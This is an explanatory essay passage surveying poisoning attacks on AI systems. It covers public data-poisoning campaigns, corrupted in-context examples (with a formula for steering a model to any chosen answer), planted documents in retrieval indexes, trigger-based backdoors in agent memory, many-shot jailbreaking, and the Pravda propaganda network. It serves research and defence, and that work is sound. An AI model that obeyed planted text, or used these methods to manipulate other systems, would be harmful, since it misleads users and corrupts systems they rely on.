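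A group of industry insiders launched Poison Fountain, a public campaign to poison AI training data, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes the technology news site The Register. The campaign asks website operators to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data. Red Hot Cyber reports that it also encourages visitors to store and spread the data, and that its supporters want to stop AI development because they don't believe regulation will work.

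The campaign's anonymous source said an Anthropic paper from October 2025 inspired Poison Fountain by showing that a few malicious documents can make a model worse. This is presumably the paper by Souly and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic. But their models wrote gibberish only after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse for everyone, which is closer to what Fowl and colleagues tested on images. Their poison had almost no effect once 80 per cent of the images were clean. The experiment with 250 documents therefore gives little reason to expect Poison Fountain to damage models in general. The accounts of the campaign describe what its organisers want and how they distribute the data, but do not show that any developer trained on it or that any model changed as a result.

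Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, also sends fake pages to crawlers, but its aim is to waste their computing resources. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), when Cloudflare detects unauthorised crawling, it leads the crawler into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages. Training on these pages would still influence a model a little, but a filter that rejects low-quality or machine-written text might remove them first.

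Artists have a more specific goal. They use tools such as Nightshade to make small changes to a picture before publishing it, so that a model trained on many such pictures learns to associate a word with the wrong kind of image. This is a causative attack in the Berkeley sense, even though the artist only alters their own work and the developer may have taken it without permission. It is more likely to work than general sabotage, because relatively few training pictures may show a particular subject or style, so altered ones can make up a large share of them. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model trained on altered pictures makes the intended mistakes. Outsiders can't as easily tell whether artists have affected a commercial model, because they usually don't know which pictures the developer used or how it processed them.

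People can also post jailbreaks online in the hope that future models will learn to obey them. If a new model obeys one, that doesn't prove the post affected its training. The wording might have worked on any similar model, or the chatbot might have found the page through live search. A better test would be to turn search off and compare the model with a version trained on data from before the post, which usually only the developer can do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, poisoning the pretraining data achieved every goal except getting the model to comply with harmful requests.

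The best evidence that deliberately planted text reaches the pipeline concerns propaganda. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports on an audit that found material from two influence operations, Pravda and Glassbridge, in Common Crawl, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. Developers may still filter out pages in Common Crawl before training.

How soon a false claim appears in chatbots' answers can help to show whether it came from training or search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that named him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. That is far too soon for new pretraining, so the chatbots had probably retrieved his page while answering.

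## Whether corrupted examples in a prompt are poisoning

Besides false articles like the one about hot dogs, an attacker can put worked examples into a language model's context, and the model can pick up a task from them. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the context states that Einstein was German and Newton was English, and the model completes "Thomas Edison was" with "American". The examples show the model that it should give a nationality, without any instruction to do so or any change to its parameters. People use this in-context learning to sort messages or reviews when they have a few labelled examples and don't want to train a model.

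Corrupting the examples in a prompt looks like a test-time attack, because the developer has already trained the model. But the examples also closely resemble a small training set, and He et al. call their attack on them data poisoning.

Let T be the trained model, with its parameters fixed. It reads a list D of n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), followed by a query x, and returns T(D, x). If D stays the same while the query varies, the result is a function of the query alone:

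f_D(x) = T(D, x)

A different D gives a different f_D, so the examples select a function, much as a training set does. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) likewise describes in-context learning as working, on the surface, like any standard learning algorithm, which takes a training dataset and returns predictions on test examples.

This fits the causative game well. T corresponds to the learning procedure H, D to the training set X, f_D to the classifier f, and the query to the evaluation data. An attacker who edits the examples chooses A_train, and one who edits the query chooses A_eval.

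### An argument in three steps

The case for calling corrupted examples a causative attack goes like this:

1. An attack is causative if it influences the data from which a system forms its working hypothesis, meaning the function it applies to new inputs.
2. In in-context learning, the model forms that hypothesis from the examples in its context.
3. Therefore, corrupting the examples is a causative attack, even though it happens at test time.

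One could reply that T itself is the hypothesis, since training produced it, and that D and x are two parts of one input. On that view, altering D is an exploratory attack, like padding a spam message with good words.

The notation can't settle this, because any input can be split in two. A trained spam filter reads a subject line s and a body b, and we could write its decision as f_s(b), with the subject line selecting a function of the body. But nobody would call a misleading subject line poisoned training data. So it isn't enough for the second premise that the output depends on D. The model has to use the examples as evidence about how inputs relate to labels, so that different labels lead it to apply a different rule to the query. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and the answer varies between models.

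### One corrupted label in a linear model

The second premise is easiest to check in a model that predicts a number. Suppose a learner multiplies each feature of x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x. It starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the average squared error:

(1/2n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

At w = 0, the gradient of this error is −(1/n) Σ y_i x_i. A step of size η in the opposite direction gives w = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for the query is

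w·x = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i·x)

The predictor weights each label in proportion to x_i·x, a rough measure of how much that example resembles the query. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses this predictor, with η = 1, as one of its baselines for judging trained models.

If an attacker changes one label by δ, the prediction shifts by (η/n) δ (x_i·x). With 20 examples, η = 1 and x_i·x = 0.5, the attacker must change the label by 40 to shift the prediction by 1. That would be conspicuous if the honest labels were all between −5 and 5. But the attacker could pick an example that is more like the query. If x_i·x is 5, a change of 4 is enough. The attacker could also get the same shift by changing all 20 labels by 2 each, if every x_i·x is 0.5.

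A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can do this calculation while reading a prompt. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied a single simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. They worked out weights that make the layer's answer equal the prediction after one gradient step on the examples. When they trained such a layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples each, it learned almost the same weights, apart from a difference in scale.

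In this layer, w exists only as an intermediate result, but it depends on the labels exactly as it would after a real training step. A corrupted label therefore damages the answer equally in both cases, so the second premise is literally true. Von Oswald and colleagues use "training data" and "in-context data" interchangeably.

In parallel work, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) designed weights that let several transformer layers together perform one gradient step (*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*). The transformers they trained performed as well as gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues note that training may not have produced the designed weights.

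### Steering a model with one example

In a hijacking attack, someone alters the examples to make the model give one particular answer. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that replacing any single example is enough to make a one-layer linear transformer output any number the attacker wants. In the notation above, an attacker who wants the answer t sets one label to

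y_i = (nt/η − R) / (x_i·x)

where R is the sum of y_j (x_j·x) over the other examples. The formula in the proof also includes a matrix of learned weights, but the arithmetic is the same. It fails only if x_i·x is exactly zero. Alternatively, the attacker can keep an ordinary-looking label and calculate a suitable input to go with it.

Both R and x_i·x depend on the query, so the attacker has to know the query in advance. In this respect, hijacking resembles targeted poisoning, in which the attacker prepares training images so that the model misclassifies one known picture of a fish.

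Anwar and colleagues also attacked eight-layer transformers with the same general design as GPT-2, an early language model. They trained these on regression tasks and gave them 40 examples with 20 features each. Altering one example's input usually brought the answer very close to the attacker's target, but altering labels generally worked only if the attacker changed several.

This may partly reflect the search method. Ordinary least squares, which fits the weights with the smallest total squared error, was also hard to attack by changing one label in the same kind of search. But its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so a large enough change to one label would nearly always have worked, and the search may have stopped too early.

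Longer prompts protected the models against an attacker who could alter a fixed number of examples, but not against one who could alter a fixed share. This follows from the formula, since an attacker altering a single label would have to change it by 400 if the prompt had 200 examples instead of 20. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining data did not protect against backdoors planted with a fixed number of documents, probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger, while every honest example in a regression prompt influences the answer.

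Adversarial training helped here too. After training on prompts with three altered examples, the models also resisted attacks that altered seven. Adding it at the end of training worked about as well as using it from the start. If T plays the role of H, adversarial training amounts to the defender choosing a learning procedure that tolerates bad data.

### Which algorithm, if any

Attacks calculated from the one-step formula made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but didn't produce the chosen answer. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that these models don't perform a single gradient step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a method that also uses the curvature of the loss, and Akyürek and colleagues found behaviour closer to least squares in larger models.

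The second premise doesn't depend on who is right about this. SpamBayes learns mostly by counting words, and people can still poison it. The premise requires only that the model form its rule from the examples by some method.

A more serious problem is that researchers trained all these transformers only on regression tasks, each laid out as a list of examples followed by a query, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results from such transformers are weak evidence about language models.

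Under their strict test, an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning only if training the model on the examples D with that algorithm, then giving it the input x alone, always produces the same output as giving the original model D and x together. They tested a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on four text classification datasets, using one to eight examples. Gradient descent failed the test. The ten most likely next tokens differed more between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on eight examples also worked poorly, giving 42 per cent accuracy on a set of news stories. Reaching 69 per cent took 512 examples.

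Shen and colleagues also point out that ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas in-context learning is very sensitive to order. This counts against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent, but not against the claim that it is learning, since online learners are also sensitive to order. The poor results from fine-tuning are a bigger problem for the second premise. If eight examples are too few to train on but enough to prompt with, the model may be recognising a task it already knows instead of learning a new one.

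### What language models take from examples

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in prompt examples with random ones. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, two ways of getting an answer from each, and 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly every case, averaging 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

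Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the models must have learned in pretraining that a review calling a film wonderful is a positive one. The examples still helped, apparently by showing the models what kind of text they would be given, which labels to choose from and what format to use. Replacing the examples' texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

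Min and colleagues ask whether this counts as learning at test time. It does if learning includes adapting to the format and the available labels, but not if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels from the examples. Under that stricter definition, the second premise is false for these models, and an attacker who tampers with labels achieves little. An attacker who changes the set of labels or the format could still do harm.

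However, these results are averages over random errors. On one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. An attacker can also choose labels that are consistently wrong, which teach the opposite rule rather than no rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports what happens when every label in the examples is reversed. A model that is normally always right would get every answer wrong if it fully adopted the reversed rule. GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, so the examples stopped them from following the correct rule without making them adopt the reversed one. The largest models in the study fell below guessing, and they also did better than small ones when the labels had no connection with the task.

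According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), fine-tuning a model to follow instructions weakens its ability to follow reversed labels, while fine-tuning it on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restores that ability, even though those tasks include no reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models followed reversed labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one set of reviews and 52.6 per cent on another, which is close to guessing between two labels.

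So the second premise is truer of large models than of small ones, and it also depends on the task. Suppose a company sorts complaints into two internal categories, K7 and M2, and shows a model 20 labelled complaints. Pretraining can't have taught the model what K7 means, so if it sorts new complaints correctly, it learned the rule from the examples, and someone who swaps the labels corrupts that rule. With film reviews, the model may have already learned the rule in pretraining, and swapping the labels may not change its answers.

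### Attacks through altered examples

The attack by He and colleagues leaves the labels correct. A user has a pool of labelled texts and puts five of them, chosen at random, into each prompt. The attacker can alter texts in the pool but doesn't know the queries, the model or the layout of the prompt. The attacker may replace up to five words with synonyms, replace up to five characters, or add up to five tokens at the end.

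To decide what to change, the attacker runs an available model and looks at its internal state at the end of the prompt. If u_l(x) is that state in layer l, scaled to length 1, the attacker looks for the altered text x′ that solves

max over x′ of min over l of ‖u_l(x′) − u_l(x)‖

In other words, the attacker tries to disturb every layer as much as possible, judging each candidate by the layer it disturbs least.

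The search for corrupted examples has only one level, unlike in ordinary poisoning, because there is no training run. Testing a candidate only requires running the model, as in evasion.

The table gives accuracy in per cent when the attacker had altered every text in the pool. The researchers couldn't see GPT-4's internal states, so they prepared the texts for it on Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

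| Model | Task | Unaltered | Random labels | Synonyms | Added tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | Film reviews | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama2-7B | Emotions in tweets | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Llama2-7B | Grammar | 63.8 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 | Film reviews | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 | Emotions in tweets | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | Grammar | 85.8 | 82.1 | 73.1 | 69.6 |

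Random labels did much more harm here than in most of Min and colleagues' tests. Llama2-7B lost nearly 30 points when the tweets were randomly labeled. GPT-4 lost far less under every attack, perhaps because it was more capable or because the attacker had to use a substitute model. Both models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would do.

The film reviews have only two labels, so guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy, yet the synonym attack reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy to 18.5 per cent. He and colleagues don't explain this. The model may have produced something other than the two labels, or it may have reversed its answers. In the first case, the attack would have broken the model's output without teaching it a wrong rule. An attack that leaves the labels correct and searches for small changes that disturb a trained network has a lot in common with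 evasion, even if it is called poisoning.

An attacker who controls the whole pool is also an extreme case. When the attacker altered 10 per cent of the film reviews, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by more than 7 points, and with 20 per cent it fell by 15. At 10 per cent, a random selection of five examples has a 41 per cent chance of including a corrupted one, so most prompts would have been clean.

Paraphrasing the example film reviews with GPT-4 was a partial defence. It raised Llama2-7B's accuracy to 80.2 per cent when the attack had added tokens, but only to 52.1 per cent when it had substituted synonyms. A paraphrase drops meaningless tokens but tends to keep the meaning of a substituted word.

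Other attacks put a backdoor in the examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes ICLAttack, which hides triggers in the examples or the prompt to force answers the attacker has chosen, without any fine-tuning. The backdoor is both planted and triggered at test time, as in the trigger attack on test-time adaptation. The survey treats such attacks as poisoning, although it notes that they act during inference and leave the weights unchanged. A user can also attack the model by filling a long context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which can make the model more likely to comply with the next one.

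Accurate text in the context can also change a model's answer. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) studies how harmless, true statements before a question can disrupt a model's prediction. Its example is GPT-2 completing a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport. Models with more layers needed more of these statements before they changed their answer, whereas Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from extra layers in their regression tests. These contexts contain no corrupted examples, so it would be a stretch to call this poisoning.

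### Whether a hypothesis has to outlast the query

The first premise is also open to doubt. A spam filter keeps its word scores for thousands of messages, whereas f_D may exist for only a few seconds. One could insist that a system has learned something only if it retains it afterwards, in which case nothing in a prompt would count as training data.

The Berkeley definitions don't include this condition. In the causative game, training produces f, which is then evaluated on a set that could contain a single input. Some ordinary learners don't form a rule in advance either. The nearest-neighbour classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked stores its examples and computes each answer only when a query arrives. Adding mislabelled examples to that store is still poisoning.

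A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its collection of examples from one query to the next, and the examples in a prompt can last in the same way. The company with the K7 and M2 categories might keep its 20 labelled complaints in a file and put them in front of every new complaint. If a contractor swaps a few labels in the file, the model may missort complaints until someone corrects the file. An agent that stores examples in its memory has a similar weakness. Someone who copies five bad examples from a forum, asks one question and closes the window gets at most one wrong answer. The examples shape the rule in the same way in both cases, but the company's file affects many more answers.

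Who writes each part of the prompt matters more. If one attacker writes both the examples and the query, there is little reason to distinguish between them, because the attacker controls everything except the developer's instructions. The distinction is useful when the contractor can change only the file and customers write the complaints. The contractor then has A_train without A_eval, like the spammer who wants a filter to block other people's mail.

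This wouldn't count as data poisoning under NIST's taxonomy, for the same reason that corrupted retrieval indexes don't. The Berkeley criterion, however, is whether the attacker can influence the data from which the model gets its rule, and the contractor can. As with the padded spam, the label depends on which function is meant. The attack is exploratory for T, whose training the contractor didn't influence, and causative for f_D, the function that sorts the complaints.

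## Planted documents in retrieval indexes and agent memory

A nearest-neighbour classifier, like the one that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, has no training run in the usual sense, because it only stores its examples and labels a new input by majority vote among the nearest ones. Suppose such a classifier holds a million labelled complaints and uses the nearest five. An attacker who expects a particular complaint adds three near-copies of it with the wrong label. The copies displace three of the five legitimate neighbours, and the wrong label wins 3–2. Three would also be enough in a store of ten million, as long as they resemble the expected complaint more closely than the legitimate entries do.

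This is plainly a causative attack, because the store is the training set. But a retrieval system works in much the same way. Let E_k(q, D) stand for the k entries in a store D that are most similar to a query q. The two systems then compute:

- Nearest-neighbour classifier: f_D(q) = vote(E_k(q, D))
- Retrieval system: f_D(q) = LLM(q, E_k(q, D))

In both cases, the attacker adds entries to D, but NIST puts the second case under resource control, and security researchers mostly agree that it isn't an attack on training. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) write that their attack on retrieval systems does not poison any training dataset, so most defences against data poisoning don't apply. The defences they cite include one from 2022 for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

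The systems do use the neighbours differently. If somebody empties the store, the classifier can't answer, whereas the language model can still use what it learned in pretraining. The language model can also disregard a text that contradicts the others and, unlike a vote, may obey a command in a document. These differences affect how well an attack works, but they don't give a clear reason to call one store training data and the other not, especially if the retrieval system's entries are past queries with their solutions, which do the same job as labelled complaints.

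### What a planted text has to do

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook." Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted text. The system has to retrieve it for that question, and the model has to give the false answer when given the text. These conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but doesn't lead the model to the false answer. Each planted text therefore has one part that resembles the question and another that supports the false answer.

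The researchers planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five texts for each answer. The attacker couldn't see the index or query the system. The table gives results in per cent for 100 questions from each of three sets, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model.

| Question set | Texts in the index | Correct answers without the attack | Attacker's answer | Attacker's answer when the system rewords the question |
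|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70 | 97 | 87 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80 | 99 | 93 |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83 | 91 | 79 |

Making the index much larger did not make the attack harder. With 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the success rates were 95, 100 and 94 per cent. The nearest-neighbour comparison predicts this, because the planted texts compete only with the texts closest to the question. The attack also had little effect on other questions. In a test with 1,000 of them, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3 per cent and changed none of its answers.

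Simpler attacks show that both conditions matter. When the planted texts only repeated the question, the system nearly always retrieved them but gave the false answer at most 6 per cent of the time. Texts with only the false story produced the false answer in 69 per cent of cases on Natural Questions and in every case on HotpotQA, so an attacker sometimes needs only an ordinary false article.

Zou and colleagues tried four defences, one of which was rewording the question before searching. Filtering out texts with high perplexity didn't work because the planted texts read like normal prose. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because the five texts planted for each question were worded differently. The fourth defence was to retrieve more texts. With 50 texts instead of 5, at most a tenth of what the model read was planted, but the attack still succeeded 41 per cent of the time on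 HotpotQA. Many of the other 45 texts probably didn't answer the question, in which case the model had only a few genuine answers to weigh against the planted ones.

### Indexes with more correct texts, and newer models

If that explanation is right, a question is better protected when the index has many correct texts about it. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding more texts with correct answers to the indexes. The comparison includes two versions of CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) designed to work with one planted text per question. The table gives success rates in per cent.

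| Attack | Natural Questions | With more correct texts | HotpotQA | With more correct texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 | 11 | 81 | 20 |
| CorruptRAG, version AS | 89 | 14 | 100 | 10 |
| CorruptRAG, version AK | 88 | 50 | 99 | 47 |

PoisonedRAG did worse here than in the original tests even before the extra correct texts were added, perhaps because the two groups used different models or scoring. With those texts added, it mostly failed, because they crowded out many of the planted texts and contradicted the rest. Zhang and colleagues write that version AS keeps a high success rate on the expanded sets, but these figures don't support that. Version AK held up much better. The attacks were also weaker in conversations with several turns and against systems that decide for each question whether to search.

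Document processing can also make real indexes harder to poison. *Confundo* (2026) notes that real systems don't index documents verbatim and usually cut them into chunks, which may separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model. Earlier experiments often used texts too short to need cutting. *Confundo* reports that existing attacks weaken under normal processing, but it also presents a new attack that stays effective.

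Success rates vary widely among newer models. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes 15 attack scenarios against five models. The lowest success rate was 7 of 15 (46.7 per cent), for GPT-5.3, and the highest was 14 of 15 (93.3 per cent), for Llama 4. The attack splits its content between two documents, and one of them has no effect unless the system also retrieves the other. In one collection of security texts, the system retrieved both only 44.4 per cent of the time, and the overall success rate was 11.1 per cent. A success rate measured on one index may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

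The attack success rate can also make a defence look better than it is. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without planted texts, and with and without a defence. It found that defences stop some attacks but also introduce the attacker's answer where it was absent before. For example, if a defence tested on 100 questions corrects 30 poisoned answers and spoils 10 others, the success rate falls by 20 points, which hides the 10 spoiled answers.

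### Agents that learn from stored experience

An agent's memory can resemble a training set even more closely than a document index does. Many agents keep records of past tasks, each pairing a request with the steps that fulfilled it. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted records in the memories and document stores of three research agents, which handled driving, general questions and health records. The attacker needs write access to the store and a trigger phrase in the later request. The researchers chose phrases that make the retrieval software place a request far from all ordinary ones and nearest to the planted records. Requests without the phrase hardly ever retrieve those records, so the agent otherwise works as before.

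For 82 per cent of requests with the trigger, every record the agent retrieved was planted. The attack had its intended effect, such as a collision, 63 per cent of the time. The paper's summary gives an average success rate above 80 per cent, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the 63 per cent. Even 63 per cent may be too high. In one question-answering test, a rival attack controlled all the retrieved records only 2.8 per cent of the time but still succeeded 44.4 per cent of the time. That agent was wrong about 40 per cent of the time without any attack, so some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes.

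Like a backdoor in a model, this attack requires two steps, but the attacker can take both after training. The attacker must also be able to write directly to the store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) remove that requirement in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, an ordinary user sends requests that lead the agent to write misleading records into its own memory. In one test, the records suggested that patient A's data was stored under patient B. When someone later asked about patient A, the agent retrieved them and looked up patient B. The agent stored the record the attacker intended 98.2 per cent of the time on average, and later requests had the result the attacker intended 76.8 per cent of the time.

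These averages come from very small memories. For each attack, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack requests with 50 honest ones, or 10 with 30 for the question-answering agent, and the memory began with four records or none. Chen and colleagues, who used the same health-records agent, had added 700 records to its memory because nearly every attack succeeded when it had only four. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, success on one set of patient records fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent, but it stayed at about 98 per cent for an online shopping agent. *SMSR* (2026) cites another group's finding that legitimate memories already in the store make such attacks less successful. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the MINJA experiments for their idealised settings.

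MINJA also depends on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues say this is common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. But the setting's name suggests permission to train on conversations, which is different from giving one user's chat access to another user's memories.

If users share one memory, an attacker can plant a record from their own account and affect anyone who later makes a similar request, much as a spammer can affect everyone who uses a filter trained on the whole organisation's mail. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker can harm someone else only by taking over that person's account or getting text into something that person's assistant will read, such as a web page. The harm is then limited to one person, but other users' legitimate records can't dilute the planted one, and nobody else is likely to notice.

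A planted web page can outlast its removal in this way. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process in two steps. Before session t, the agent retrieves some context c_t from its memory for the request x_t. After the session, it updates the memory M with a record τ_t of everything that happened:

c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t)

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t)

The second line has the same form as the update rule for an online learner, except that M is stored text and the model's parameters don't change. Here, the attacker tampers with something the agent reads in one session, and the tampered text becomes part of τ_t. If the agent writes that text to memory, it can affect later sessions, even though the attacker doesn't tamper with anything the agent reads from outside in those sessions.

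It is less certain how well this works in practice. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack through web pages because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. They also report that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, possibly because a stored text can look harmless when the agent saves it and do damage only in a later session. The attacks by Chen and Dong and their colleagues were on research agents, so their success rates don't show how often anyone plants memories in commercial assistants, or how well those assistants resist.

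### How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims

The best-known dispute about planted web pages concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian news outlet, the audit used 15 false claims and asked each chatbot about each one in three styles (innocent, leading and malign), which gave 450 answers.

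A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found much less. Researchers ran 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern on four chatbots. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, lists no references to Pravda sites for one of NewsGuard's questions, whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social.

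The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they used different prompts and chatbots, and the chatbots may have changed between them. Leading and malign questions probably also draw out more false answers than neutral ones. NewsGuard's own figure changed too. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24 per cent on Pravda claims, which includes non-responses.

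The 33 per cent figure also doesn't show how much the network contributed. NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), a general audit of false claims in the news, found that 11 chatbots repeated such claims 30.9 per cent of the time. The chatbots may have been about as unreliable on false claims in general as on Pravda's. In the Pravda audit, about 150 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim. Only 56 of the 450 linked to the network's articles, so most of the answers that repeated a false claim had no such link. Those claims could have come from other sites or from the question itself.

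People also disagree about how the claims reached the answers. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites the same audit but attributes the result to training data. Both are possible, since an audit found Pravda material in Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia editors have cited Pravda sites as sources. A claim that enters an article this way can reach a model indirectly, through training or search, even if the developer blocks every Pravda site.

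Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics with little reliable material online. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that spread it. They see little evidence that anyone has successfully manipulated the chatbots. But somebody can fill a void on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may do this, and Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts from cases where a chatbot picks up a widely copied falsehood by accident. Counting false answers doesn't show whether a void exists or whether someone is exploiting it.

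### Separating training from live search

Researchers can separate the two routes by asking a chatbot the same questions with search on and off. They also need to ask about similar false claims that nobody has published, because a chatbot may go along with almost anything a question suggests. The numbers below are invented counts of false answers to 100 questions of each kind.

| | Search on | Search off |
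|---|---:|---:|
| Claims that the network published | 30 | 6 |
| Similar claims that nobody published | 4 | 4 |

With search off, the published claims produced only two more false answers than the unpublished ones. Training on the network's pages or chance could explain those two. Turning search on added 24 false answers for published claims and none for unpublished ones, so most of the problem would come from search. If the first row were 30 and 28, training would be the more likely explanation, although the model might have learned the claims from other websites.

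Search can also reduce false answers by finding fact-checks. In a test described in the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot both called two of NewsGuard's claims false and linked to fact-checkers. A small difference between search on and search off could therefore result from two larger effects that mostly cancel out.

Another approach uses timing, as with the false article about hot dogs. If a chatbot repeats details that appear only on a page published after the model's release, it must have found them through search. The test has to use a fixed version of the model, because developers sometimes train a model further after release. It should also use a new account, so that the chatbot can't draw on memories of earlier conversations.

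Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids and published one new page for each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Their opening example is a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child, when the only pages about it come from someone who wants to sell it.

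The chatbots used or cited the planted page in 31 per cent of the answers, and usually did both. The rate was 42.3 per cent for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines. The other pages were on new sites that search engines had to find for themselves. Only 26.8 per cent of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. The tone of the question and the choice of chatbot made no large difference.

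These figures measure something narrower than the Pravda audits did. Guerra and colleagues counted an attack as a success whenever the page's content or a link to it appeared, even if the chatbot also warned the user. They also assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the topic in the attacker's terms, so the test doesn't cover a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children without naming Ulvexa. The results fit what Zhang and colleagues found when they added correct texts to an index, since a data void is a topic with almost no correct texts to compete with the planted one.

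The study shows that a single page can influence chatbots through search alone. This makes search a plausible explanation for the Pravda results, but it doesn't rule out training, because the Pravda network had been publishing for years before the audits. If the study's pages stay online and a crawler collects them, a future model may train on them, and anyone repeating the test on that model will have to invent new products to rule out training.

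## Repeated fine-tuning on users' data and feedback

A web page can reach a future model only if a crawler collects it. A chatbot's developer already has whatever people type into the chatbot, and may train a later version on it. In this loop, users write prompts and some of them rate the answers, often with a thumbs up or down. The developer stores the prompts, answers and ratings in a log L_t, filters it, and trains the next version:

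w_(t+1) = Train(w, filter(L_t))

Fine-tuning may start from the parameters w of the current version or of an earlier model. A prompt is a test input for version t when someone types it, and may become training data for version t + 1 weeks later. The padded spam had the same double role in a filter whose owner retrained it.

### Which products learn from their users

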